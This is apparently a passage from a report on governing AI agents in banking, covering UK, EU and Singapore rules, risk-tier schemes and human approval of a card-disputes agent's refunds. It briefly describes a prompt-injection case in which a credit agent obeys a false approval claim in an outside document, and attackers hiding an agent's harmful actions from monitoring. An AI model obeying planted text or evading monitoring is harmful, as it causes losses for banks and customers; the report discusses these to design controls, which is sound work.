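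The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026, examined AI in retail financial services. The Senior Managers Regime will not change as a result, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, although the law firm expects the regulator to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. It is difficult to decide how much uncertainty an executive may reasonably accept. No test covers every route an agent might take through a claim, so "reasonable steps" cannot mean predicting them all, but they could include limiting what the agent can do when the tests prove incomplete.

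The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, has separate model risk principles for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce the risk from models that perform poorly. The PRA expects a senior manager to be responsible for the whole framework. The bank therefore has another accountable executive, who answers for how it manages model risk but not for every refund an agent makes.

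Unlike the new US guidance, the PRA's principles do not exclude agents. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it is hard to argue that a language model falls outside the definition merely because it produces words. But the principles do not specify which of the disputes team's refunds a person must approve, so the bank has to turn general expectations about classification, validation and restrictions on use into controls on the agent's work.

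The FCA's paper of 19 October is closer to daily practice. It followed a recommendation by the House of Commons Treasury Committee and contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). It covers AI that a firm builds, buys or receives as part of another system, including tools that only help staff make decisions. Its expectations would still apply to a disputes team whose vendor had switched the agent on in an update.

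National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to seek expert help where they need it. The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. Its paper creates no new rules and leaves firms to apply the examples in proportion to the risk.

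The FCA's examples of poor practice support the case for giving an agent an owner before launch. Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving AI uses. The FCA does not report how common these failures were, and its examples do not show whether early governance reduced losses.

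The FCA also applies its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA criticises inflexible automated processes that create barriers for vulnerable people, and wants customers to know what they can do if something goes wrong. The disputes agent might perform well overall and still treat some customers badly. People who have recently lost a partner may struggle to find a receipt, and an agent that closes claims after seven days without evidence would refuse them more often. The owner would have to compare outcomes across groups of customers and give customers a workable way to reach a person.

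The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five UK bodies that produced relevant regulatory material over 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools. The disputes manager is unlikely to follow all of it, so the second line can help by turning it into one set of requirements and recording which parts are law and which are advice.

### European Union: credit scores and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their use. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. An agent that only settles card disputes is not in that class. If the bank later asked it to decide whether a customer with frequent disputes should keep their credit limit, it might become high-risk. A precise purpose statement would help the owner notice this before launch.

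Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes understanding a system's limits, recognising their own tendency to trust its output too much, overriding its results and stopping it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to follow the provider's instructions, to monitor the system and to keep its logs. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system may have duties as both provider and user.

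Together, the articles require human reviewers to have the authority to change a credit decision, so an approval button is not enough for a junior employee who can only see the decision. The articles do not require a person to approve every decision. The bank can combine individual approval, monitoring and intervention, as long as the people involved can do their jobs effectively. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties for credit scoring until 2 December 2027, but other EU law already applies.

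One such law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

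The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the article broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, splitting the work between two organisations could have left the person without protection.

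The judgment did not concern an agent and a reviewer at the same bank, so it is less certain to apply to them. But its reasoning makes nominal human approval a weak defence. If staff follow an agent's credit recommendation almost every time without considering the case themselves, a court might treat the recommendation as the real decision. The bank would be in a stronger position if reviewers could see the underlying evidence, had time to read it and sometimes disagreed with the agent.

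For card disputes, the main difficulty is deciding which refusals are significant enough. Refusing £3,000 to someone who needs it for rent might have a similar effect to refusing a loan, but refusing a £15 claim probably would not. The article sets no amount, so the owner could send every large refusal to a person and offer human review to anyone who contests a smaller one. This would catch some errors that an approval threshold based on refunds would miss.

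The European Banking Authority (EBA) has not added separate rules for agents. After comparing the AI Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025, it found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. EBA staff have called for human checks in remarks to a newspaper, which help show how the authority thinks but are not binding. Banks' binding duties come from other sources, including the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk.

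### Singapore: proposed guidelines for all AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but how well a bank follows them can affect MAS's assessment of the bank's risk. Institutions would have 12 months to adjust after MAS issues the final text.

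The proposal would make the board and senior management responsible for oversight. Banks would have to identify their uses of AI, keep an up-to-date inventory and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. Controls over data, testing, human oversight, third parties and changes would depend on that assessment. Banks would choose their own approval thresholds. A refund agent that acts alone would probably score higher on reliance than one that drafts proposals, so the amount of human approval would affect the risk assessment as well as depend on it.

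According to the Financial Stability Board's draft, MAS also convened Project MindForge in 2023, a consortium of financial institutions, technology companies and other partners that produced an AI risk management toolkit in March 2026. The toolkit can help a bank apply the guidelines, but neither it nor the MAS-backed SAFR white paper has the same status as the guidelines.

### Running one agent in several countries

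A bank could use much of the same governance for a disputes agent in London, Frankfurt, New York and Singapore because supervisors' expectations overlap. It could keep one register, one set of test results and one record of who approved each change, with local additions. The bank remains responsible in all four places even when a vendor supplies the agent. The texts that discuss human oversight generally call for more of it where the risk is greater, and the Financial Stability Board, the FCA and the EU all distinguish real oversight from nominal approval. None of them sets an amount above which a person must approve a refund.

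Personal accountability would need more adjustment between countries. In the UK, the bank has to link the agent to a senior manager's statement of responsibilities. EU banking law now requires a statement of duties for each senior staff member, while Singapore has guidelines on identifying the managers responsible for core functions. The United States has no equivalent of the UK regime for all banks, but regulators can act against individuals for misconduct. A single global owner might understand the software but lack authority over staff or customers in a particular country. Each local business would then need its own accountable manager with the power to restrict the agent there.

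Whether the agent counts as a model also differs between the UK and the US. A UK bank that follows the PRA's principles has good reason to put the agent through its model risk process, while its New York branch could point out that the US guidance excludes it. Using the UK process in both places would be simpler than keeping two standards for the same software, and US examiners are unlikely to object to additional testing. The New York staff should still record that this is the bank's own policy, so that nobody later mistakes it for a US requirement.

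Customers' rights to human intervention also differ by jurisdiction. The GDPR by default restricts significant decisions that are fully automated. The UK relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more of these decisions but keeps safeguards such as the right to contest them and obtain human intervention. A bank could offer human review of refusals everywhere, but it would need staff for this even in countries where the law might not require it.

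Adopting the strictest rule everywhere does not work for deadlines, because human approval takes time. UK and EU payment rules generally require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reason to suspect the customer of fraud. Under Regulation E, a US bank normally has ten business days to investigate a reported debit-card error, and can often take longer if it credits the customer provisionally. Different rules cover other disputes, such as those about goods that never arrived. If the disputes agent sends every refund over £300 to a three-day approval queue, that might be acceptable in New York but break the law in London. The London owner would need enough reviewers to clear urgent claims within a day, or a higher approval threshold for unauthorised payments.

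## How an agent is assigned to a risk tier

Supervisors expect closer oversight of riskier agents but mostly leave banks to work out which agents are riskier. Banks do this by assigning each agent, or each of its tasks, to a risk tier that sets the controls it must have. For the card-disputes team, the tier determines whether a person has to approve refunds, how much testing the agent needs and who must be able to stop it.

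Banks already tier conventional models by how much money depends on them, how staff use them and whether the results affect people outside the bank. IBM Promontory keeps those criteria and adds autonomy. It warns that agents often belong in a higher tier than their components would individually. A model that reads delivery records and a tool that posts refunds may each look low-risk, but an agent that combines them can misread a record and post a refund based on the error.

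### What goes into a tier

Two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, measure autonomy by the number of consequential steps an agent takes between human checks. Their formula for the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps, 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ, where *h* is the chance at each step, works like the earlier calculation of errors over six steps. At 1% per step, doubling the run to twelve steps raises the chance from about 6% to about 11%. (Nagaraj and Lee describe the growth as faster than proportional, but their formula makes it slightly slower.)

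Value at stake is the loss a single action can cause, such as £1,000 for an average large refund, whereas the disputes agent's blast radius is about £65,000 in a working day. Nagaraj and Lee would also count towards the blast radius any permissions the agent has but does not normally use, because an attacker might use them. If the disputes agent were technically able to pay any account, its blast radius would be much larger than its refund totals suggest.

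Reversibility depends on both noticing an error and being able to undo it. Nagaraj and Lee calculate recoverability as the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. If the disputes team noticed half of its wrong refunds in time and recovered 90% of those, recoverability would be 45%, and the bank would still lose more than half the money. A team that rarely checks small refunds should not score them as fully reversible, even though the ledger entry is easy to undo.

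Szpruch and colleagues count financial, regulatory and customer harm together as impact, because a score based only on the bank's financial losses would miss the harm to a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. They separately score exposure, which is how often the agent runs and how open it is to outside material. The disputes agent is highly exposed because it reads documents from merchants and customers, either of whom may have a reason to mislead it.

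The last criterion is how often the agent's behaviour can change through retraining, a new prompt or a vendor's update. An agent that changes often is harder to tier because its test results go out of date sooner.

Szpruch and colleagues treat an agent's impact and authority (the actions it may take) as the main drivers of its tier. Autonomy, exposure and poor recoverability then increase the risk. Szpruch and colleagues give no formula, so two reviewers could assign the same agent to different tiers.

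### One model, several tiers

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes four levels of authority: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In credit, for example, an agent might retrieve an applicant's data, recommend terms, issue terms that a person has approved, or approve and refuse loans alone. The bank needs more evidence as the agent's authority grows, even if the model stays the same. A person who makes the decision using an agent's summary can explain it, but if the agent refuses the loan, the bank needs records that allow it to reconstruct the refusal.

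Szpruch and colleagues sort uses into four tiers:

- **Tier 1, assistive.** The agent drafts, searches or recommends, and cannot act on its own.
- **Tier 2, bounded workflow.** It carries out several steps within set boundaries, using a few tools, and its actions are reversible.
- **Tier 3, high-impact governed execution.** It influences or carries out actions with material financial, regulatory or customer impact.
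- **Tier 4, critical autonomous systems.** It can independently commit the bank to actions with significant and possibly irreversible consequences.

The disputes agent could fall into any of the first three tiers using the same model. It is in tier 1 if it fetches the proof of delivery or proposes a refund for staff to enter, tier 2 if it posts refunds that a person has approved, and tier 3 if it posts refunds without approval.

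An agent's tier depends on the consequences of its output as well as its authority. Szpruch and colleagues list credit decision support as a typical tier 3 use, even though the agent may only advise, because a bad recommendation can seriously affect a borrower. An agent that recommends is in tier 1 only if its advice has limited consequences or people check it properly.

The table below summarises the controls for each tier. Szpruch and colleagues do not specify separate stop powers for the two lowest tiers, so those entries are inferences. The tier 3 requirements carried over into tier 4 are also inferences.

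| Tier | Logging | Human review points | Limits | Validation | Stop powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts, outputs and sources | Before any consequential step | Read-only access and no outside effects | Checks for errors, leaks and misuse | Staff can ignore the output or withdraw the tool |
| 2 | Tool use and each change of state | Approval, or an equivalent workflow control, before actions with outside effects | Approved tools only, with minimum permissions | Tests of each capability, including hostile inputs | Staff can refuse an action or suspend the agent |
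| 3 | A full record that staff can replay | When a rule requires it or the software detects a problem | Rules written in code and checked at every step | Formal risk assessment and monitoring for drift | Software blocks forbidden steps and staff can take over |
| 4 | As tier 3, with high-frequency monitoring | Independent approval of critical actions, by two parties where appropriate | Nothing allowed without explicit permission, in an isolated environment | As tier 3, with regular governance reviews | Software halts the agent at any violation, with containment and rollback |

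The schemes disagree about human review in the higher tiers. IBM Promontory uses the tier to set the intensity of human review and other controls. Szpruch and colleagues say that tier 3 must no longer rely mainly on a person reviewing actions as they happen. They argue that agents work faster than people can check, that reviewers usually see only a summary, and that long workflows overwhelm reviewers. For the disputes agent, the bank can combine the two approaches by having staff approve the 48 or so large refunds a day while software enforces the rules on all 480.

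Numbered levels can also be confusing because some schemes count in the opposite direction. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from Santander's AI laboratory, uses five levels of autonomy. At L0 a person reviews every output, and at L4 people check afterwards and look mainly at exceptions. L4 is reserved for well-understood work with little potential for catastrophe, whereas tier 4 in the other scheme is for the most dangerous agents. A bank that uses both schemes should record the level and the tier separately in its agent register.

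A review point can also make the tier assignment circular. Suppose the disputes agent is in tier 2 because staff approve every refund. Its owner might then argue that a tier 2 agent handling reversible refunds needs less approval, but without that approval the agent would no longer belong in tier 2. The register should therefore list the controls that the tier assignment depends on, and removing any of them should trigger a new assessment.

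### Adding, multiplying and setting gates

A bank with dozens of agents will want a more consistent method than case-by-case judgement. One option is the Agentic Risk Score proposed by Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*. It combines four scores from 1 to 3, for autonomy (A), reversibility (R), blast radius (B) and how often the agent's behaviour changes (M):

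ARS = *w*ₐA + *w*ᵣR + *w*ᵦB + *w*ₘM

The bank chooses the weights, which add up to one. Aldridge and Krawciw would require extra controls, including drift monitoring and a kill switch, for agents that score 2.5 or higher, although they call this threshold provisional.

For example, an agent that sends payments to suppliers' accounts at other banks and needs approval for some of them scores 2 for autonomy. It scores 3 for irreversibility because the bank is unlikely to get the money back, and 3 for blast radius because one fault could affect payments across the whole bank. Its software rarely changes, so it scores 1 for changeability. With equal weights, its average score is (2 + 3 + 3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25, so the stricter controls don't apply to it.

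Averaging lets a low score offset a high one, even when the two are unrelated. Stable software may make an error less likely, but it does not help the bank recover a lost payment. With equal weights, an agent needs 10 of the 12 possible points to reach the 2.5 threshold. An agent that scores 1 for changeability can reach it only by scoring 3 on everything else. Three of the nine possible combinations with a 3 for both irreversibility and blast radius still fall below the threshold.

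Changing the weights would help, but they would have to change a lot. The payment agent reaches 2.5 only if irreversibility and blast radius together carry at least two-thirds of the total weight, assuming autonomy and changeability split the rest equally. Each bank sets its own weights, so the result may also depend on who chooses them, and an owner who wants a quick launch should not be able to adjust them.

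Aldridge and Krawciw also score reversibility inconsistently. They give a fraud agent a 1 because nobody can fully undo the harm of declining a legitimate payment, but they give a hedge fund 2 to 3 and describe its reversibility as "impaired". A higher total means more risk, so the fraud agent's 1 lowers its risk score even though the harm is hard to undo. With equal weights, the fraud agent's total is between 2.0 and 2.5. Scoring irreversibility instead, with 3 meaning hard to undo, raises it to between 2.5 and 3.0. A bank that uses the formula should score irreversibility and write down what each number means.

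Nagaraj and Lee instead estimate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. For the agent register, they shorten this to autonomy × reversibility × blast radius, but do not give a scale or cut-offs. Here too, "reversibility" has to mean irreversibility. Their full formula defines severity as the size of the harm multiplied by one minus recoverability, so an agent whose errors are easier to undo gets a lower result.

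The table below applies these methods to the payment agent, a disputes agent that posts refunds on its own, and an agent that drafts letters for staff to send. The 1-to-3 scale for the product is illustrative. The last row uses hard gates, which are conditions that call for strict treatment whatever the agent's other scores.

| | Payment agent | Disputes agent | Letter-drafting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
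| Autonomy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Irreversibility | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Blast radius | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Changeability | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average, equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Product of the first three (maximum 27) | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| Hard gates triggered | Payments access, irreversible actions | Payments access, regulated effect on customers | None |

Averaging the scores gives the payment agent and the disputes agent the same result, although only the payment agent can lose large sums permanently. Multiplying them separates the two agents, partly because the multiplication leaves out changeability. But multiplying also lets low scores offset high ones. An agent with scores of 1, 3 and 3 gets 9, barely more than the 8 for an agent that scores 2 on everything.

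Using real probabilities and amounts avoids the arbitrary scale, but a rare disaster can still have the same expected harm as a small, more likely loss. A 1% chance of losing £5,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing £5 million both have an expected loss of £50. A bank could easily absorb the first loss, but the second might cause serious trouble. Nagaraj and Lee therefore treat expected harm as an amount to budget for and examine the worst outcomes separately.

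They also warn against estimating each factor separately and then multiplying the averages. An attacker who takes control of an agent may make harmful actions more likely, hide them from monitoring and widen the agent's access, all at once. In their simulation, expected harm was 2.1 times what the separate averages implied. The inputs were illustrative, so the figure does not apply to a real bank, but multiplying the averages would still underestimate harm whenever the factors rise together.

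The hard gates come from de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues. They would profile each agent on ten factors, including autonomy, external exposure and reversibility, without reducing the profile to one number. Access to payments, regulated effects on customers, security exposure and the right to take irreversible actions should all remain visible, and low scores elsewhere should not offset them. The payment agent therefore gets strict treatment even if its software is stable.

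Nagaraj and Lee offer a mathematical argument for a gate on irreversible harm. They prove that if possible irreversible losses exceed the bank's limit, no amount of detection or recovery can make the agent acceptable, so the bank has to prevent the action. The proof assumes that ordinary review cannot intercept the action. They count an approval step as prevention if it uses a separate authorisation path outside the agent's control. The result therefore supports a payment system that releases money only after approval more than it supports a reviewer who watches the agent's activity on a screen.

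However, a gate based on payments access does not distinguish between an agent that sends millions to other banks and one that can refund no more than £5. If every gate put an agent straight into the top tier, the second line would spend much of its time on minor agents, and owners would have less reason to limit an agent's powers. It would be better for a gate to set the minimum tier and for the other scores to determine whether the agent goes higher.

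### The disputes agent's tier

Aldridge and Krawciw score a customer-service agent that can make refunds and resolve disputes by itself, much like the disputes agent. They give it 3 for autonomy, 1 to 2 for reversibility, 2 for blast radius and 2 for changeability. With equal weights, the overall score is between 2.0 and 2.25, below the threshold. However, the form is ambiguous about which way the reversibility scale runs. If it runs the other way, the range becomes 2.25 to 2.5, and the agent might need the stricter controls.

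The tier is clearer with gates. The disputes agent has access to payments and its decisions affect customers' legal rights, so it should not be in the lowest tier. Using the four tiers of Szpruch and colleagues, a bank could put any agent that posts money in at least tier 2, provided the payment system enforces human approval. Without enforced approval, the minimum would be tier 3, or tier 4 if the payments could be large and hard to recover.

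Under this rule, a disputes agent that posts refunds by itself belongs in tier 3, as long as the refund system ensures that it can pay only the account that made the original payment. The bank can usually recover the money, and a full day of wrong refunds would cost about £65,000. There is a case for tier 4, since Szpruch and colleagues list autonomous transactions as a typical use there, but the restricted destination and limited losses fit tier 3 better. If the agent could choose the destination account, an error or a fraudster could send money where the bank couldn't recover it, and tier 4 would be appropriate.

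A disputes agent's power to refuse claims also supports putting it in tier 3. If the agent could refuse claims but not pay them, a bank that looked only at the gate for access to payments might put it in tier 1, even though its refusals could deprive customers of thousands of pounds. The gate for regulated effects on customers prevents this mistake.

### Tiering by agent, task or run

The disputes agent's tasks, such as looking up a payment or posting a refund, carry different risks. Nagaraj and Lee would assign each agent a tier in the register. Szpruch and colleagues instead assign a tier to each use case, so the same capability can have stricter controls in one workflow than in another.

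Assigning one tier to the whole agent is simple, and nobody has to decide during a claim which rules apply. But if the disputes agent also answers staff questions about the dispute rules, tier 3 controls on those answers would add cost but little protection. A separate tier for each task avoids this, provided the tasks really are separate.

The steps in handling a single claim usually depend on each other. Reading a merchant's document looks like a tier 1 task on its own because it changes nothing in the bank's systems, but what the agent reads determines whether it pays. Szpruch and colleagues describe a credit agent that retrieves an outside document containing a false statement that a committee has approved the release of a memo. If the agent relies only on written instructions, it may believe the statement and release the memo, even though the reading step had no power to release anything.

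The bank can give the whole run the highest tier of any task in it. If a disputes run may end in a refund, the tier 3 requirements for logging and testing apply from the first lookup. Human review can stay at the steps that move money or refuse a claim, so a person does not have to approve every lookup. A run that only answers a question can stay in tier 1 if the bank's software prevents it from reaching the refund system.

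The rule also makes it harder to keep an agent in a low tier by splitting its work. A team could register one agent that reads evidence, another that calculates refunds and a third that posts whatever amount it receives. The first two have no access to payments, and the team could describe the third as a simple tool that makes no decisions, but together they do what the original agent did. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that individually valid permissions can combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised, and they recommend recording how agents delegate work and share tools. The second line should assign a tier to the whole chain, including any ordinary software in it.

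Splitting by volume has a similar effect. If the disputes team replaced its agent with ten copies that each handled 1,000 claims a month, the worst day for each copy would cost about £6,500. But if all ten used the same language model, one bad update could affect them all on the same morning, and the bank would still lose about £65,000. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents on a shared model should get almost no credit for being separate. Blast radius should therefore cover every agent that the same fault could affect.

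A team can also split the transactions themselves, for instance by posting a £900 refund as three refunds of £300. Software can detect this by adding up refunds for the same claim or customer. Splitting may be innocent, as when a customer disputes three separate purchases, so a match should prompt a check rather than an automatic accusation.

### Who can overrule the owner

The owner proposes the tier but has a reason to prefer a low one. Szpruch and colleagues have the first line lead the assignment and the second line verify that the tier is consistent with the bank's policy, but they do not say which line decides if the two disagree. IBM Promontory also has the second line challenge tiers, and has internal audit check whether the bank applies them consistently. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues make the business responsible and accountable for an agent's authority, while risk and compliance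 staff are only consulted.

Consulting the second line is too weak a check for an agent that can move money. A sensible rule would let the second line raise a tier immediately but require both lines to agree before lowering it. A tier that is too high takes up staff time and delays the launch, but the bank can correct it later, whereas one that is too low may come to light only after a loss. The owner should be able to appeal to a risk committee, because a second line that isn't affected by delays has a reason to be overcautious.

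De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a similar asymmetry for autonomy. Increasing an agent's autonomy requires documented human approval and a way to reverse the change, as well as independent validation if the agent's work is material. The approval expires after a set time. But a violation or sign of drift can reduce the agent's autonomy at once. They stress that no agent earns more authority automatically, which matters for the disputes agent because a thousand correct £40 refunds are weak evidence of how it would handle a £5,000 claim.

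The second line should also own the scoring guide. If one owner thinks "firm-wide" blast radius means every customer and another thinks it means every branch, their scores are not comparable. Two reviewers could score a sample of agents independently, without seeing the owner's proposal, and compare the results. Frequent disagreement would suggest the definitions need revising.

### Events that force a new assessment

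A change to an agent may require new tests, a new tier or both. Nagaraj and Lee require fresh validation after a vendor updates the language model, as do the schemes described earlier. If the tests show the same error rate and behaviour, the tier can stay the same. Giving the agent access to a new payment system may require a new tier, because the agent could do more damage even if every test result stayed the same.

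Szpruch and colleagues reassess an agent when any of their five criteria gets worse, which can happen without a software change. If the disputes agent's workload tripled to 30,000 claims a month, a day of entirely wrong refunds would cost about £194,000. A register that tracks only new models and prompts would miss this. The owner should set a volume limit for the current tier and report when the agent approaches it. Other changes outside the software include a new type of customer, a faster payment method that leaves less time to recover money, and staff cuts that slow down checks.

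Han adds the loss of evidence to the list of triggers. In an experiment with FICO credit data, a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by just 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor who had only the new model could not reproduce the original refusal. If a vendor stops giving the bank access to old versions or detailed records, the bank may no longer be able to justify letting the agent decide alone, even if the agent's accuracy has not changed. Han also treats a new arrangement of agents as a material change, because rearranging the same models can lead to different decisions.

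Some incidents call for restricting an agent immediately, before anyone completes a new assessment. If the disputes agent tries to pay an account that did not make the original payment, the team could return it to recommending refunds while they investigate. Repeated attempts to exceed a limit matter even when the software blocks every one, because safety may depend on that block more than was assumed when the agent's tier was set. Reviewing the agent on a fixed date catches gradual changes that no trigger picked up.

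### Whether tiers predict losses

None of these schemes comes with a test of its tiers against banks' actual losses. Szpruch and colleagues illustrate theirs with examples, as does IBM Promontory. Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is calibrating their model to real deployments. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues ran two simulations, but neither tested whether hard gates sort agents better than a score does.

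Aldridge and Krawciw come closest by scoring a real failure, although it did not involve an agent. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund whose managers made their own investment decisions with borrowed money, shrank from about $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks in July 2026. Aldridge and Krawciw gave the fund 1 for autonomy, 2 to 3 for reversibility, 3 for blast radius and 1 for changeability. They note that a score based only on autonomy and changeability would have made the fund look safe. The full formula with equal weights also makes it look safe, with a score between 1.75 and 2.0. One case scored after the event cannot validate or refute a method, but this one shows the same weakness that the payment agent did.

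A bank could run a better test on its own incidents. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would assign past cases to tiers using only the information available beforehand, and the bank would then compare the tiers with the losses. It would have to allow for the controls already in place, since a high-tier agent may cause only small losses because people and software stop its errors. The comparison would be fairer if the bank also counted the blocked errors and estimated what each would have cost.

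## Human review points and what reviewers catch

Most tier schemes rely on staff approval at some point, and the card-disputes agent would probably need it for refunds over £300. Staff would then review 1,000 refunds a month, including the 20 wrong ones that cost the bank £20,000. The share of that £20,000 the bank saves depends on how many of the 20 errors reviewers notice and whether the bank's software enforces their decisions.

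### One approval, step by step

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes software that sits outside an agent and can interrupt it at any stage of a task. To escalate a decision, the software suspends the agent, saves its state and waits for someone with more authority to respond. That person can accept, reject or change the agent's proposal, or let the agent continue with fewer powers.

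For a £900 refund on a sofa that never arrived, the process might have six steps:

1. The agent proposes to refund £900 to the card that paid, because the courier has no signature.
2. The system suspends the agent and stores the proposed instruction where the agent cannot edit it.
3. The system picks a reviewer who may approve refunds of that size, has not worked on the claim and has no link to the customer or the merchant.
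4. The reviewer sees the instruction next to the payment record, the customer's statement and the courier's record.
5. The reviewer approves, changes or refuses the refund, and the system records who decided, when, and what evidence the screen showed.
6. The refund system pays exactly what the reviewer approved, or nothing.

If the system recorded only that someone had approved the claim, the agent could still change the details. It might post £1,900 instead of £900, or pay a new account after reading a forged email. Tallam's design saves the exact instruction just before it goes to another system, so the refund system can check that what arrives matches what the reviewer saw. The saved copy should include the purpose as well as the amount and recipient, because a customer may have two disputes with the same shop and approval of one should not settle the other.

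An approval also has to expire, because the facts can change. Suppose a reviewer approves the sofa refund on Monday and the merchant refunds the customer on Tuesday. If the bank's system releases its own refund on Wednesday, the customer receives the money twice. Tallam puts a time limit on any authority that a person or an agent passes on, and a bank can put one on each approval.

The system also needs a rule for when a reviewer doesn't respond. Tallam describes a simple pause that can end at a time limit, after which the agent continues. That might suit a short technical check, but for an approval it would treat a missing response as consent. An unanswered refund request should stay on hold or go to another reviewer.

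Each approval should work only once. If the refund system posts the £900 but fails to send its confirmation, the agent might try again. Tallam's design gives the instruction an idempotency token, a unique code that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeat. If the reviewer changes the refund to £600, the system should store the new instruction and release only that one. A reviewer who raises the refund above their own limit should need a colleague's approval.

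These details matter most for actions that the bank cannot undo. Tallam sorts actions by whether a later action can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires the bank's rules to explicitly authorise those that cannot be reversed. The bank can stop a payment without having to repair the result only until it sends the instruction to the payment system. A refund to a customer's own account is at least partly reversible, but a letter refusing a claim may not be, because the customer may act on it before a correction arrives.

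In this design, explicit authorisation means a rule, which need not involve a person. A bank could authorise thousands of irreversible payments with one general rule, so the owner has to specify which also need individual approval. Reversals may need approval as well. Under Tallam's scheme, a rule that permits an action under a condition also permits undoing it if the condition later fails. If the courier found the missing signature a week later, the agent might take £900 back from a customer who had already spent it.

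Tallam tested the software that applies the rules and keeps the records, but not how well people answer the questions it sends them.

### Where to put the review point

Tallam identifies seven points at which software can intervene, from the agent's first plan to the sealing of its records. The disputes team's choice narrows to four of these.

| Review point | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer cannot see | An error they would miss |
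|---|---|---|---|
| On the plan | The steps and sources the agent intends to use | What the evidence will show | The agent later misreads a delivery date |
| Before an irreversible step | The exact amount, recipient and purpose | Evidence the agent ignored, unless the screen lists it | The merchant's second document contradicts the first |
| At the final output | The finished case and letter | How the agent reached its answer | A convincing letter relies on the wrong payment record |
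| On exceptions | Cases that the software flags, with the reason | Every case that looked normal | A confident mistake stays within all the limits |

Reviewers can correct a plan before anything has happened, although Tallam notes that most agent software offers little means of stepping in at that point. People may also take plans more seriously than single actions. Outside banking, users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a step, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But a programmer may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the figures do not show that users find more mistakes in plans.

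The disputes agent follows much the same plan for every claim, and staff would gain little from approving it 10,000 times a month. The owner could approve the standard plan once, before launch, and have the agent stop only when it departs from that plan.

Review just before payment suits large refunds better, because the reviewer can still prevent the loss and knows exactly what they are approving. But the agent has chosen the evidence the reviewer sees. If the merchant sent two documents and the agent opened only one, a refund based on that one may look sound. The reviewer's screen should therefore list every document on the claim, including those the agent did not open.

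Reviewing the final output works for an unsent draft letter. If the agent has already posted a refund, the same check is an ex-post review, even if the bank calls it something else.

Szpruch and colleagues favour exceptions. In their scheme, the agent runs without a reviewer until it fails a rule check, breaches a threshold, takes an unusual sequence of steps or reports too much uncertainty. Staff then see far fewer cases, but they can catch only what the software flags. If it flagged 12 of the month's 20 wrong large refunds and reviewers noticed half of those, the bank would stop six. The disputes team could use both methods, with a person checking every large refund before it posts and only the flagged cases among the small ones. (How high to set the line between large and small is a question of cost as well as risk.)

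### What reviewers add in lending

People can rely on AI advice too much or too little. Automation bias means accepting a machine's proposal too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that this includes both following wrong advice and overlooking problems the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that was right. A disputes reviewer with automation bias pays wrong refunds, while one with algorithm aversion refuses refunds that customers are owed.

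*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of a Chinese company whose AI recommends whether to lend to a small business, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then interviews the applicant for about 30 minutes and makes the decision. The company had let its AI decide alone from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought officers back after regulators capped interest rates and competition increased.

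For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officers' terms with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' terms earned more on average, but their contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. Officers added more when they used information the AI lacked, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower was in a lawsuit.

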